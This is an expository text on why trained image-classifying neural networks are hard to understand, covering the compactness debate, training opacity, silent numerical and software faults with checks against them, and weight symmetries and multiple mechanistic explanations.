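Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, which store knowledge about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. The weights have to be complicated because the visual world is complicated, but people can only grasp compact descriptions. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which are all compact. In the running example,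 these are the twenty-line listing, the cross-entropy loss and Adam. Lillicrap and Kording also conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the connections that result.

Comparing tic-tac-toe with Go illustrates why a compact description of a trained network may not exist. A few instructions are enough to avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe, such as completing a row when possible and blocking the opponent's row otherwise. Go also has short rules, but nobody has reduced strong play to a short list. A programmer can write compact code that trains a network to play Go well, but the resulting skill takes a great many weights to store. On this view, recognising objects is like playing Go.

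Lillicrap and Kording accept that engineers can compress image classifiers up to a point, but say the result is still too large for a person to take in. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, is more hopeful. She cites networks that perform as well with a fraction of their weights, and a finding that as many as 95 percent of a model's weights could be guessed from the other 5 percent. She concludes that shorter and perhaps more understandable descriptions are possible. But 5 percent of the running example is about 6,400 weights, and 5 percent of AlexNet is about 3 million. Guessing the rest also does not explain what any of the weights do.

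### Whether understanding has to be compact

The dataset is a large omission from the compact description, as Lindsay points out. The architecture, objective and learning rule do not determine a particular network without the images. The running example's training images take up about 138 megabytes, so the code and training data together are about 270 times as long as the weights as a description of this network. The listing also does not name the ten categories, and with other labelled images the same code could produce a classifier of flowers or road signs. The code is a useful, compact explanation of how such classifiers are produced, but it does not explain how this one recognises a cat.

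The requirement of compactness can also be disputed. In a direct reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. They argue that people would still understand the code better, because they know how its levels fit together and can trace the effects of a mistake. A mistake in a network's architecture often has effects that nobody can explain. They exaggerate how well people understand code, as the patched climate models in Creel's account show, but their example does illustrate that a longer description can be easier to understand than a shorter one.

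In a passage that Ierusalem and Senin quote, Lillicrap and Kording hold that compactness has been necessary so far, but allow that people may find ways of "meaningfully arguing about non-compact systems". They also concede that there could be an intermediate language, more informative than the code and shorter than the weights. Physics has such a language for gases. Nobody could communicate the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure summarise it in a few numbers and allow accurate predictions.

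Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the analogy carries over to brains. There is good reason to doubt it for networks too, because temperature is an average over largely interchangeable atoms, whereas rearranging a filter's weights changes what it detects. An intermediate language for networks would probably need names for many distinct parts. One candidate for these parts is circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out an identifiable step. Such a language might be useful even if it were far too long to learn in full.

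Go suggests that people can understand parts of a skill that nobody can summarise. Players have names for recurring patterns. A group of stones with two "eyes", or separate enclosed spaces, is safe from capture, and a "ladder" is a chase whose outcome a player can often read many moves ahead. Together these concepts do not give a method for winning, but players can use them to explain why particular moves work. Similarly, someone who understands the edge filter can predict its response to a new patch without knowing any of the other 127,000 weights.

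In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner hold that people understand something to the extent that they can roughly predict its behavior without exact calculation, answer a range of questions about it, and intervene to control it. They distinguish two obstacles to understanding a trained network. Training does not supply an explanation of it, and any explanation that researchers later work out may not be simple. Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns the second obstacle. It gives a good reason not to expect one short account of everything a classifier does, but it does not show that researchers will fail to explain individual units or groups of units.

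### Whether people understand the learning process

Stein and Raidl challenge the argument's further assumption that people understand how the code produces a network. A short rule can have consequences that are hard to foresee. One of their examples is the rule next x = 4x(1 − x), which after ten repetitions gives about 0.530 if x starts at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. They argue that training creates similar difficulties because it is sensitive to the initial weights, involves feedback, and depends on the training data.

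The program draws the initial weights at random, and the distribution it draws them from can affect how well the network learns. In a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues, a network failed to learn with one distribution but succeeded with another that differed in a single setting. In a 2010 experiment by Glorot and Bengio, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. Such differences are partly due to saturation. Some activation functions, unlike ReLU, are nearly flat for large inputs, so a unit in that range produces tiny gradients and the weights feeding into it hardly change.

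A reader of the code therefore often cannot predict whether training will succeed, how long it will take or how accurate the network will be. The listing in the running example does not mention the distribution of starting weights, because PyTorch chooses one by default. However, the evidence comes from older designs, and Ioffe and Szegedy found that batch normalisation makes the choice of distribution less critical. Stein and Raidl also do not claim that every small change in an individual starting weight matters, so the comparison with the one-line rule is loose.

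*Feedback* arises because each weight's update depends on the current values of the others. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and training should make ab equal 1. With the loss (ab − 1)², the gradient for a is 2(ab − 1)b, and the gradient for b is 2(ab − 1)a. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the gradient for a is zero, so only b moves at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, b becomes 0.2. This makes the gradient for a nonzero, so the next step changes both weights. In the running example, well over 100,000 weights affect one another in this way at every update.

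Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback helps explain why researchers have no manageable formula for the weights of a realistic network after a given number of steps. A reader has to run the program to find the weights, so general claims about training depend on repeated experiments, with the usual problems of biased designs and misused statistics. Feedback alone cannot explain the difficulty, because gradient descent on a linear model has it too, and mathematicians can work out where that process ends. The difficulty in deep networks comes from feedback combined with many layers and nonlinear steps such as ReLU.

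Both the content and the order of the training data affect the trained network. Stein and Raidl describe a 2009 experiment in which Bengio and colleagues trained a network to classify shapes, first using squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network's accuracy on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang changed a single training image too slightly for a person to notice, and the trained model's predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to have a large effect, so ordinary noise in a photograph would probably do much less. Still, someone who had the code and could see every training image could not have predicted by eye which test images the model would get wrong.

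Lillicrap and Kording could reply that understanding a learning rule does not require predicting every weight, just as understanding evolution does not require predicting every species. This argument is convincing for general explanations, such as why gradient descent tends to reduce the loss, but less so for the properties that distinguish one trained network from another. Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn, but they also suggest looking for simpler, coarser descriptions of training. Luo and colleagues show both the promise and the current limits of that approach. They derived the bell-shaped pattern of influence mathematically for random weights, but had to train networks and measure them to discover that the pattern widens with training.

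## How the software that runs a network can mislead, and how it is checked

The twenty-line listing specifies the arithmetic of the running example, but other people's software carries it out. That software can compute the same convolution in several ways, and some of its faults change the network's scores without producing an error message. The network may therefore compute the wrong function even when the code and weights are correct.

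### From a line of Python to the processor

The expression `self.conv1(x)` requests a convolution but doesn't specify how to compute it. PyTorch passes the image and the filters to a numerical library, which contains routines written for a particular kind of processor. On Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), this library is usually cuDNN. cuDNN has several convolution routines, and PyTorch can time them on the first call and keep the fastest. The GPU then runs that routine in groups of 32 parallel threads, each of which computes part of the result.

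A programmer can also compile the network with `torch.compile` to make it run faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A component called TorchDynamo reads the program's bytecode, the intermediate form in which Python executes it, and extracts a graph of the network's operations. TorchInductor then optimises this graph and translates it into C++ for ordinary processors or into Triton, a language for GPUs. Another compiler turns the resulting code into machine instructions. Compilation may merge operations, so the ReLU after the first convolution may no longer exist as a separate step.

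### Four methods for one convolution

A library can compute a convolution directly, by sliding the filter along the image, or with the matrix multiplication described earlier. It can also use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image and the filter as sums of waves. The convolution then takes only one multiplication per wave, and the program transforms the result back. This saves computation when the filter is large. For the small filters in most CNNs, many libraries use a method named after the mathematician Shmuel Winograd.

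Take a row of four pixels p, q, r, s and a filter with weights a, b, c. The two outputs are ap + bq + cr and aq + br + cs, which require six multiplications. Winograd's method computes four products instead:

- m₁ = (p − r) × a
- m₂ = (q + r) × (a + b + c)/2
- m₃ = (r − q) × (a − b + c)/2
- m₄ = (q − s) × c

The first output is m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and the second is m₂ − m₃ − m₄. Multiplying out the brackets gives the original expressions. The combinations of weights add almost no computation, because the program can compute them once after training and store them. For one row of the edge filter, −1, 0, 1, and the pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, the four products are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and both outputs are correctly 1.

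In exact arithmetic, all these methods give the same answer. Computers round, however. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can store are 8 apart. A program that adds 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gets 100,000,000 again. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Winograd's method is prone to this kind of loss. In the first output, m₁ contributes −ra, while m₂ and m₃ together contribute +ra. These terms cancel in algebra, but the program has already rounded the products that contain them, so rounding errors remain in the output.

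The problem grows with the number of outputs that the program computes at once. *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) counts the multiplications for different block sizes and proves that the worst-case error grows at least exponentially with block size. The table lists its counts for a 3×3 filter beside condition numbers from *NOVA* (Lohia, 2025) for the one-dimensional version of each method. A condition number is a limit on how much a calculation can magnify small errors.

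| Outputs computed together | Multiplications per output | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct method) | 9 | – |
| 2×2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4×4 | 2.25 | 42.5 |
| 6×6 | 1.78 | 2,075 |
| 8×8 | 1.56 | 196,900 |

The errors are usually harmless with 32-bit numbers and small blocks, but they can severely reduce accuracy in the 16-bit formats that engineers use to save time and memory. *Winograd Convolution for DNNs* (2019) reports that VGG-16 recognised 10 percent of images with one fast variant in 16-bit arithmetic and 65 percent with another that needed the same number of multiplications. When Lohia ran six trained networks in 16 bits with 6×6 blocks, their accuracy fell to between 4.7 and 10.8 percent. Replacing whole numbers such as 2 and 3 in the method's formulas with fractions such as 3/5 and 7/6 raised accuracy to at least 75 percent with the same weights. The test was harsh because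 Lohia deliberately stored the formulas' constants in 16 bits too, and keeping them in 32 bits reduces the loss of accuracy. Error also grows with filter size. In *DWM* (2020), the error of 32-bit Winograd convolution approached that of 16-bit arithmetic once filters were 7×7 or larger.

### Why identical training runs give different networks

On a GPU, many threads may add their parts of a sum to the same place in memory, in whatever order they finish. If three threads hold 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the total is 0 in one order and 1 in another. Activations rarely differ so much in size, so the order usually affects only the last digits of a score. This can change how a trained network classifies a picture only if two categories are almost tied.

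Training can magnify the difference, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that varying results from libraries such as cuDNN can matter as much as changing all the starting weights. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026), Summers and Dinneen also found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows can substantially change performance.

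In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues measured how much the results of identical training runs differ. They trained six image classifiers 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 2,304 runs. In some set-ups they fixed the seeds of the random number generators, so that every run had the same starting weights, dropout and planned order of images. Even with fixed seeds, the same GPU and the same library versions, the accuracy of one network, WRN-28-10, ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories.

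For camels alone, accuracy ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 percent. The test set contained only 21 camels, so the worst run recognised 8 and the best 19. Camels also had the largest gap of any category, and with so many categories, some large gaps will occur by chance. The 2.9-point range in overall accuracy is stronger evidence.

Summation order is one cause of variation between runs. Parallel programs that load the images can also deliver them out of the planned order. When the framework times cuDNN's routines to choose the fastest, its choice may change from one run to the next, and a different routine will round differently.

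How much the software contributes to the variation between training runs depends on the network. LeNet5 has about 108,000 weights, not many fewer than the running example. When Pham and colleagues trained it without fixing the random seeds, its accuracy on handwritten digits ranged from 8.6 to 99.0 percent, because four of the 16 runs hardly learned anything. With fixed seeds, the range was at most 1.2 points, so random starting weights mattered far more than rounding. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) found the reverse for a ResNet-50 trained 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. It attributed 74 to 87 percent of the standard deviation in the network's results to the GPU's calculations.

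In 2020, 83.8 percent of the 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Pham and colleagues were unaware of variation caused by the software or unsure whether it existed. The libraries Pham and colleagues tested are now old, but results still vary from run to run. Coakley and Gundersen recently completed 18,600 training runs, with 100 seeds for each of 186 experiments. For image classifiers, average performance did not predict how widely the results varied. A single published accuracy therefore describes one trained network, and running the same code again may well produce a better or worse one.

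### Faults that leave the weights intact

A trained network can also give wrong results even when its weights file is correct. An image with the wrong dimensions is easy to notice because the program usually stops. Faults that produce an array of the right size are harder to catch.

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) collects 375 faults from code repositories, a programmers' forum and interviews with 20 developers, excluding bugs inside the frameworks. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels in the wrong position and couldn't understand how the program ran at all. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 86 percent had encountered faults in the preprocessing of training data.

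*Colour order* is a simple example. Some image libraries return the channels as red, green, blue and others as blue, green, red. The running example accepts either, because both are 32×32 arrays with three channels. If a programmer trains it with one order and runs it with the other, the network receives a red truck as a blue one. The effect is the same as swapping the red and blue weights in all 16 first-layer filters. *MLModelScope* (2020) warns that preprocessing errors can be hard to debug because they may affect only a small subset of the inputs. The CNN might still recognise most trucks by their shape, so its accuracy would fall but not collapse.

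*Resizing* is less obvious because different methods can have the same name. Suppose a program shrinks the four pixels 1, 0, 0, 1 to one. Plain bilinear resizing averages the middle two and returns 0. Antialiasing, which takes in a wider area to avoid losing fine detail, gives about 0.42. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) notes that the Pillow library antialiases by widening the area it averages, while scikit-image blurs the picture first. In its tests, a classifier's top-ranked category depended on how the software had resized the photograph. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), which compares the speed of image-loading software, turns antialiasing off in two libraries for its bilinear tests.

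The consequences can be serious in medicine. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, trained a CNN with about 130,000 weights to outline a fetus's head in ultrasound images, then calculated the head's circumference from the outline. The average error on hospital images was 2.34 mm. They then applied the same weights to images from a cheap handheld probe. These images are taller than they are wide, but the network takes images one and a half times as wide as they are tall.

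Stretching the pictures to fit squashed the head by a factor of about 2.3 along one axis, and the average error was 49.45 mm. A method that kept the proportions, found the head and then ran the network again on a closer crop reduced the error to 16.12 mm. The study covers only 18 patients, and part of the remaining error comes from comparing measurements made on different machines, but the threefold difference came entirely from how the software prepared the images. The hospital images already had the right proportions, so tests on them could not have exposed the problem.

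*SysNoise* (2023), an earlier attempt to measure such mismatches systematically, trained more than 20 networks with one set of software and tested them with another. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 that classified 76.39 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly with its original software. Where the paper tested several alternatives, the figure is an average.

| Change in the software | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
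|---|---|
| Different program for decoding JPEG files | 0.98 |
| Different resizing method | 0.75 |
| Conversion to another colour format and back | 0.09 |
| Pooling output size rounded up instead of down | 1.24 |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.00 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 |
| All of these combined | 3.95 |

The pooling entry concerns channels that the windows do not fit exactly. If the windows are two wide and the channel is seven, one program discards the last column and returns three columns, while another returns four. The running example avoids this discrepancy because its channels are 32, 16 and 8 wide.

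Testing one change at a time can give false reassurance. One such change is *reduced precision*, such as storing weights as 8-bit integers. A program typically scales the weights so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them. If the largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for about 0.299. This change alone lowered the ResNet-50's score by only 0.06 points, as the table shows, but adding it to other changes lowered the score by a further 1.09 points.

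They also tried to make a network less sensitive to the software by varying the resizing method at random during training. Average accuracy across six resizing methods rose from 74.5 percent with training on Pillow's bilinear method alone to 76.2 percent with random variation. This training teaches the network to tolerate a mismatch, but it produces new weights, so it cannot repair a network that is already trained.

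*Mode errors* come from forgetting `net.eval()`, the line that switches the network to evaluation mode. Suppose a channel has the value 5 at some position, and the mean and variance stored during training are 3 and 4. Leaving aside the scale and shift, batch normalisation should return (5 − 3)/√4 = 1. In training mode, it uses the current batch's mean and variance instead, so if the batch mean is 5, the result is 0. In PyTorch, each pass in training mode also updates the stored means and variances, so later outputs can still be wrong after the programmer adds the missing line.

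### Errors in the compiler

Compiled code can give wrong results even when the programmer has made no mistake. Li and colleagues searched PyTorch bug reports from the two years to April 2025 for cases where PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, had silently changed a model's output. From 2,542 reports, they identified 116 such bugs that the developers had confirmed and explained. In the final year, bugs of this kind made up 57 of the 138 compiler reports that the PyTorch team marked as high priority. One of them stopped a commercial-scale language model, OLMo, from learning properly.

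In one case, a small model stored the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and was supposed to return the next number each time it ran. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. To save time, the compiler reuses an earlier graph when it detects no relevant change. Here it failed to track the model's internal counter, so it reused a graph that was out of date.

The other bugs arose at various stages of compilation. Some occurred when the compiler translated operations into low-level code, often operations with unusual settings or extreme values. The largest group, 25 bugs, involved operations that overwrite data in memory, typically while another variable refers to the same data. The running example is simpler, so it is probably less exposed to these bugs than most of the programs in the reports. But the programmer could not tell from the listing whether the compiler is correct, because the listing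 is the same either way.

### What each check can show

*Comparing two frameworks* is the most direct way to look for wrong arithmetic. An engineer loads the same weights into PyTorch and TensorFlow, gives both the same image, and compares the activations layer by layer. Rounding causes small differences. A larger difference means that one program is faulty or that the two follow different conventions, and the engineer can narrow the search by finding the first layer where it appears. The cosmologists in Creel's example also had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before their two packages fully agreed.

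Agreement between frameworks is weaker evidence, because both may call cuDNN and share its faults. If the engineer swaps red and blue before passing on the image, both will return the same wrong scores. The choice of test cases matters too. Li and colleagues tried five existing compiler-testing tools, which together detected 33.8 percent of the silent bugs in their benchmark. The tools mostly compiled and ran each model once, so they could not have caught the counter that went wrong on the fifth run. A new tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to rewrite existing tests so that they create conditions similar to those behind known bugs. It found 23 more bugs, and PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them.

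*Deterministic modes* make a program produce exactly the same result every time. Pham and colleagues list the steps: fixing the random seeds, loading the images with a single process, restricting cuDNN to routines that always add in the same order, and running the remaining order-dependent sums on one thread. Coakley and Gundersen cite work by Zhuang and colleagues, who concluded that controlling only one part of the software does not effectively reduce the overall variation. With full control, five training runs in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) followed exactly the same curve.

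Determinism makes training slower. Running everything on a single processor thread would guarantee the order of every sum, but Pham and colleagues estimate that many networks would then take months or years to train. Determinism is most useful for debugging, since any difference between two runs must come from something the programmer changed. It does not make the result correct, because a deterministic program repeats any bug it contains.

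*Gradient checks* test the code that computes how each weight affects the loss. The programmer changes one weight slightly in both directions and compares the measured slope with the gradient from backpropagation:

gradient ≈ (loss at w + h − loss at w − h) / 2h.

In the earlier example with the loss (ab − 1)², the formula for b's gradient gives −2 when a is 1 and b is 0. With h = 0.01, the two losses are 0.9801 and 1.0201, and the measured slope is −0.04/0.02 = −2, as expected. The check fails if h is too small. With h = 0.00000001, both losses round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the measured slope is 0. A successful check shows only that the gradient matches the loss as the programmer wrote it, so it will not detect an unsuitable loss or wrong labels on the images.

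*Run logs* record what happened in a single run, which provides some of what Creel calls run transparency. A useful log for a CNN would include the library versions, the seed, the resizing method, the colour order, the mode and a fingerprint of the weights file. Such a log would make the cause of Gao and colleagues' threefold difference in error easy to find. But a log contains only what someone thought to record, and few logs would reveal that a cosmic ray had flipped one bit of a weight after the program loaded it. The balloon telescopes in Creel's account therefore carry hardware that can detect and repair such flips.

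*Formal verification* replaces test cases with a proof that covers every input of a given kind. The proof can be about the software, such as that a routine always returns the convolution defined in its specification, or about a trained network, such as that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture can change its category. Either kind of proof can mislead if it models the arithmetic inaccurately. Lohia verified the new Winograd formulas in exact fractions, but the standard formulas are also correct in exact fractions, and networks using them failed in 16 bits. *SysNoise* cites an argument by Jia and Rinard that a verifier must accurately model the effects of floating-point computation for its conclusions to be reliable in practice.

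A proof about small changes to a picture describes the learned function near that picture, but not the steps by which the network reaches its answer. The checks on the software describe neither. The network in the running example could pass all of them before training, when its weights are random and its scores are useless. Two frameworks would agree on the scores, repeated runs would match to the last digit, and the gradients would be correct. After training, it could pass them whether it recognised cats by their ears or by the sofa behind them.

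## Different weights that compute the same function

The weights and the inference code together determine the learned function, but many different sets of weights can produce the same function. An engineer could change the running example's weights file in an enormous number of ways without changing any image's scores. Most of these changes only rename or rescale the network's parts. But two networks can also compute the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so an explanation of one may be false of the other.

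### Reordering the channels

Suppose the edge filter is the fifth of the 16 filters in the first layer, and an engineer swaps it with the twelfth, along with the two channels' biases and batch normalisation values. The edge channel now reaches the second layer in position 12. Each of the 32 second-layer filters has a 3×3 grid for every incoming channel, so the engineer also swaps the grids for channels 5 and 12 in every filter. The second layer then adds the same products in a different order, so its sums are the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* gives the general proof for a hidden layer with biases, and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that it extends to the channels of CNNs.

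There are 16 × 15 × … × 1 ways to arrange 16 channels. Mathematicians write this number as 16!, and it comes to about 21 trillion. The engineer can reorder each hidden layer independently, so the possibilities multiply. For the three convolutions and the dense layer of 100 units, the total is

16! × 32! × 64! × 100!,

a number with 296 digits. The 64 channels of the third block each pass 16 numbers to the dense layer, and those 16 have to move together. The colour channels and the ten scores must stay where they are, because their order has a meaning outside the network.

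The equivalence is exact in algebra, although on a computer, adding the same products in a different order can change the last digits of a score, as it does on a GPU. "Channel 5" is therefore only a position in a file. If the running example is trained twice from different random weights, there is no reason to expect the two fifth channels to detect the same thing.

### Scaling a filter

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so for any positive number a,

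ReLU(ax) = a × ReLU(x).

If an engineer doubles the weights of the edge filter to −2, 0, 2, its response to a sharp edge rises from 3 to 6. Halving the weights that the next layer applies to this channel restores the original sums.

In the running example, max pooling and batch normalisation come between the ReLU and the next convolution. Pooling causes no difficulty, because the largest of four doubled numbers is double the largest of the originals. Batch normalisation can undo the change by itself if the engineer doubles the stored mean and halves the scale:

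(scale / 2) × (2x − 2 × mean) / √(variance + ε) + shift

is equal to the original expression. During training, nobody needs to make this correction. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that batch normalisation cancels a positive scaling of the weights before it, since it measures the mean and variance of the scaled values. The tiny constant ε makes the cancellation slightly inexact in practice.

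In the running example, 212 channels and dense units feed a ReLU, and each can be scaled by its own positive factor. A large weight is not necessarily important, because a later step may shrink its effect. The factor cannot be negative, because multiplying the edge filter by −1, for example, turns its response of 3 into −3, which the ReLU replaces with zero. No later weight can recover that signal.

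### Folding batch normalisation into a convolution

Once training has ended, a convolution can take over the multiplication and addition of a batch normalisation that directly follows it, as in Ioffe and Szegedy's arrangement. It needs these new values:

new weight = weight × scale / √(variance + ε)

new bias = (bias − mean) × scale / √(variance + ε) + shift.

Suppose the edge filter has a bias of 0, and batch normalisation has a mean of 1, a variance of 4, a scale of 1 and a shift of 2. Ignoring ε, batch normalisation turns the filter's response of 3 into (3 − 1)/2 + 2 = 3. The folded filter has weights −0.5, 0, 0.5 and a bias of (0 − 1)/2 + 2 = 1.5. On the same patch, it gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. On a uniform patch, both versions give 1.5.

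These formulas do not apply to the running example, where ReLU and pooling separate each convolution from its batch normalisation. The dense layer can absorb the third batch normalisation, which comes just before it, because it takes that output without padding. That would remove 128 trained weights and leave every score the same, so even the number of weights is not a property of the learned function. Folding each of the other two into the convolution after it fails at the borders. If batch normalisation adds 1 to a channel, the next convolution's bias can account for the extra 1s in the interior, but at the border some of the grid lies over padding, which stays at 0.

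### Whether these are the only equivalences

A ReLU network can have further equivalences, which Zhao and colleagues call hidden symmetries. For example, if pixels range from 0 to 1, the edge filter's largest possible response is 3. With a bias of −4, the ReLU would always output 0, and small changes to the filter's weights would not change the network's output for any image.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with two layers of weights have no equivalences beyond reordering and positive scaling, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on at the same boundary. For deeper networks, whether other equivalences exist depends on the architecture and the particular weights. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, these additional equivalences, called hidden symmetries, became less likely as layers got wider and more likely as networks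 got deeper.

Reordering and scaling channels do not affect what a network detects. A channel that responds to wheels still does so after an engineer moves and doubles it, and a researcher who knows about the change can find the matching channel. Folding removes a step of arithmetic but doesn't change the later activations. An explanation of the learned algorithm still holds after these changes, provided that it doesn't depend on a channel's number or the raw size of a weight.

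### The same answers by different steps

A deeper difference can arise in a network with only two hidden units. The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two networks that compute it:

- Comparing network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
- Counting network: ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a, b | Hidden units of the comparing network | Hidden units of the counting network | Output of both |
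|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The comparing network has one unit for "a but not b" and another for "b but not a". The counting network adds up the inputs and makes a correction when both are on. After the input, the counting network's values are the same for 1, 0 and 0, 1, so no reordering or scaling of units can turn one network into the other.

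The two networks agree on the four inputs in the table, but not on every input in between. If a and b are both 0.5, the comparing network returns 0 and the counting network returns 1. Likewise, two CNNs that give the same labels to 10,000 test images may disagree on other images, which could reveal that they work differently.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested whether internal activations can reveal such a difference. They built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each transformer followed one of six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. They then generated 100 variants for each procedure, all at least 96 percent accurate. Their score is near 1 when the activations of two groups of networks are too similar to tell apart.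 It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The researchers knew the procedures in advance because they had written them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a case of different weights computing the same function. They studied small networks, not designed by hand, that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it at every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows the network's outputs for all its inputs at that resolution. The activations of each hidden unit also form a picture, so a reader can see what every unit contributes.

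One of the networks generates a picture of a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. They describe the retrained network's picture as "effectively identical" to the original.

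The networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units show irregular patchworks, and the two halves do not become symmetric until the output. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes one eye, whereas every such change in the other network distorts the picture in a way that has no recognisable meaning.

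Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised pattern a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

To test whether the order was there but spread across combinations of units, Kumar and colleagues plotted the main directions in which each layer's activations vary, and changed random combinations of weights instead of single ones. The main directions looked only slightly more orderly, and the contrast between the networks remained. It also remained when the networks used ReLU throughout.

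The evidence still covers only a skull, a butterfly and an apple, all from a website where people had guided the search, and the judgement that one network is more orderly rests largely on looking at the pictures. Training on a single skull also does little to make a network learn that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead to a more unified representation. Their experiment does show that two networks can produce nearly identical outputs while being organised very differently inside.

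### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even when the weights are fixed, researchers may find more than one explanation of how the network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use a term from statistics, calling an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the standards for a valid explanation. They tested the standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover learned algorithms from networks' internal parts.

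Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, meaning every connected part of the network that leads from the inputs to the output. With the rest of the network deleted, 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then searched for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

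Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. They took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for units that could correspond to the intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, saved the activations of the chosen units and inserted them while the network processed another input. The output had to change exactly as the formula predicted. They found perfect matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

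The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates.

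The totals make the explanations seem to disagree more than they do. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit in a similar network. In half of them, a certain unit computes "not both inputs are on", and in the other half it computes "neither input is on". Both labels fit because the unit's activation is highest when neither input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are, so the threshold for treating it as a yes-or-no gate can go in either gap. Other labels differ only for combinations of activations that can never occur. Describing the unit as a graded count of the inputs that are on would replace many of these supposedly incompatible explanations.

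### What carries over to image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw one picture, and Méloux and colleagues studied small dense networks, mostly on logic problems, so neither experiment involved an ordinary convolutional classifier. Because a CNN shares its filters across positions, it cannot have the kind of fracture in which one first-layer edge detector handles the left half of a picture and a different one handles the right. It could still use separate groups of filters for cats on sofas and cats on grass.

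As with the XOR network, test accuracy cannot establish that a classifier's internal steps are orderly, and a circuit that reproduces the network's answers is not necessarily the only one that does. The numbers from the XOR network do not apply to a CNN, however. A CNN is far larger, which would tend to increase the number of explanations, but its task is also harder, which may leave fewer spare units.

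Questions about a network therefore differ in how much someone must know to answer them, as the following table illustrates.

| Question | After reordering or scaling | In another network with the same function |
|---|---|---|
| Would the label change if this patch were grey? | Same answer | Same answer |
| Does the network have a wheel detector? | Same answer | May differ |
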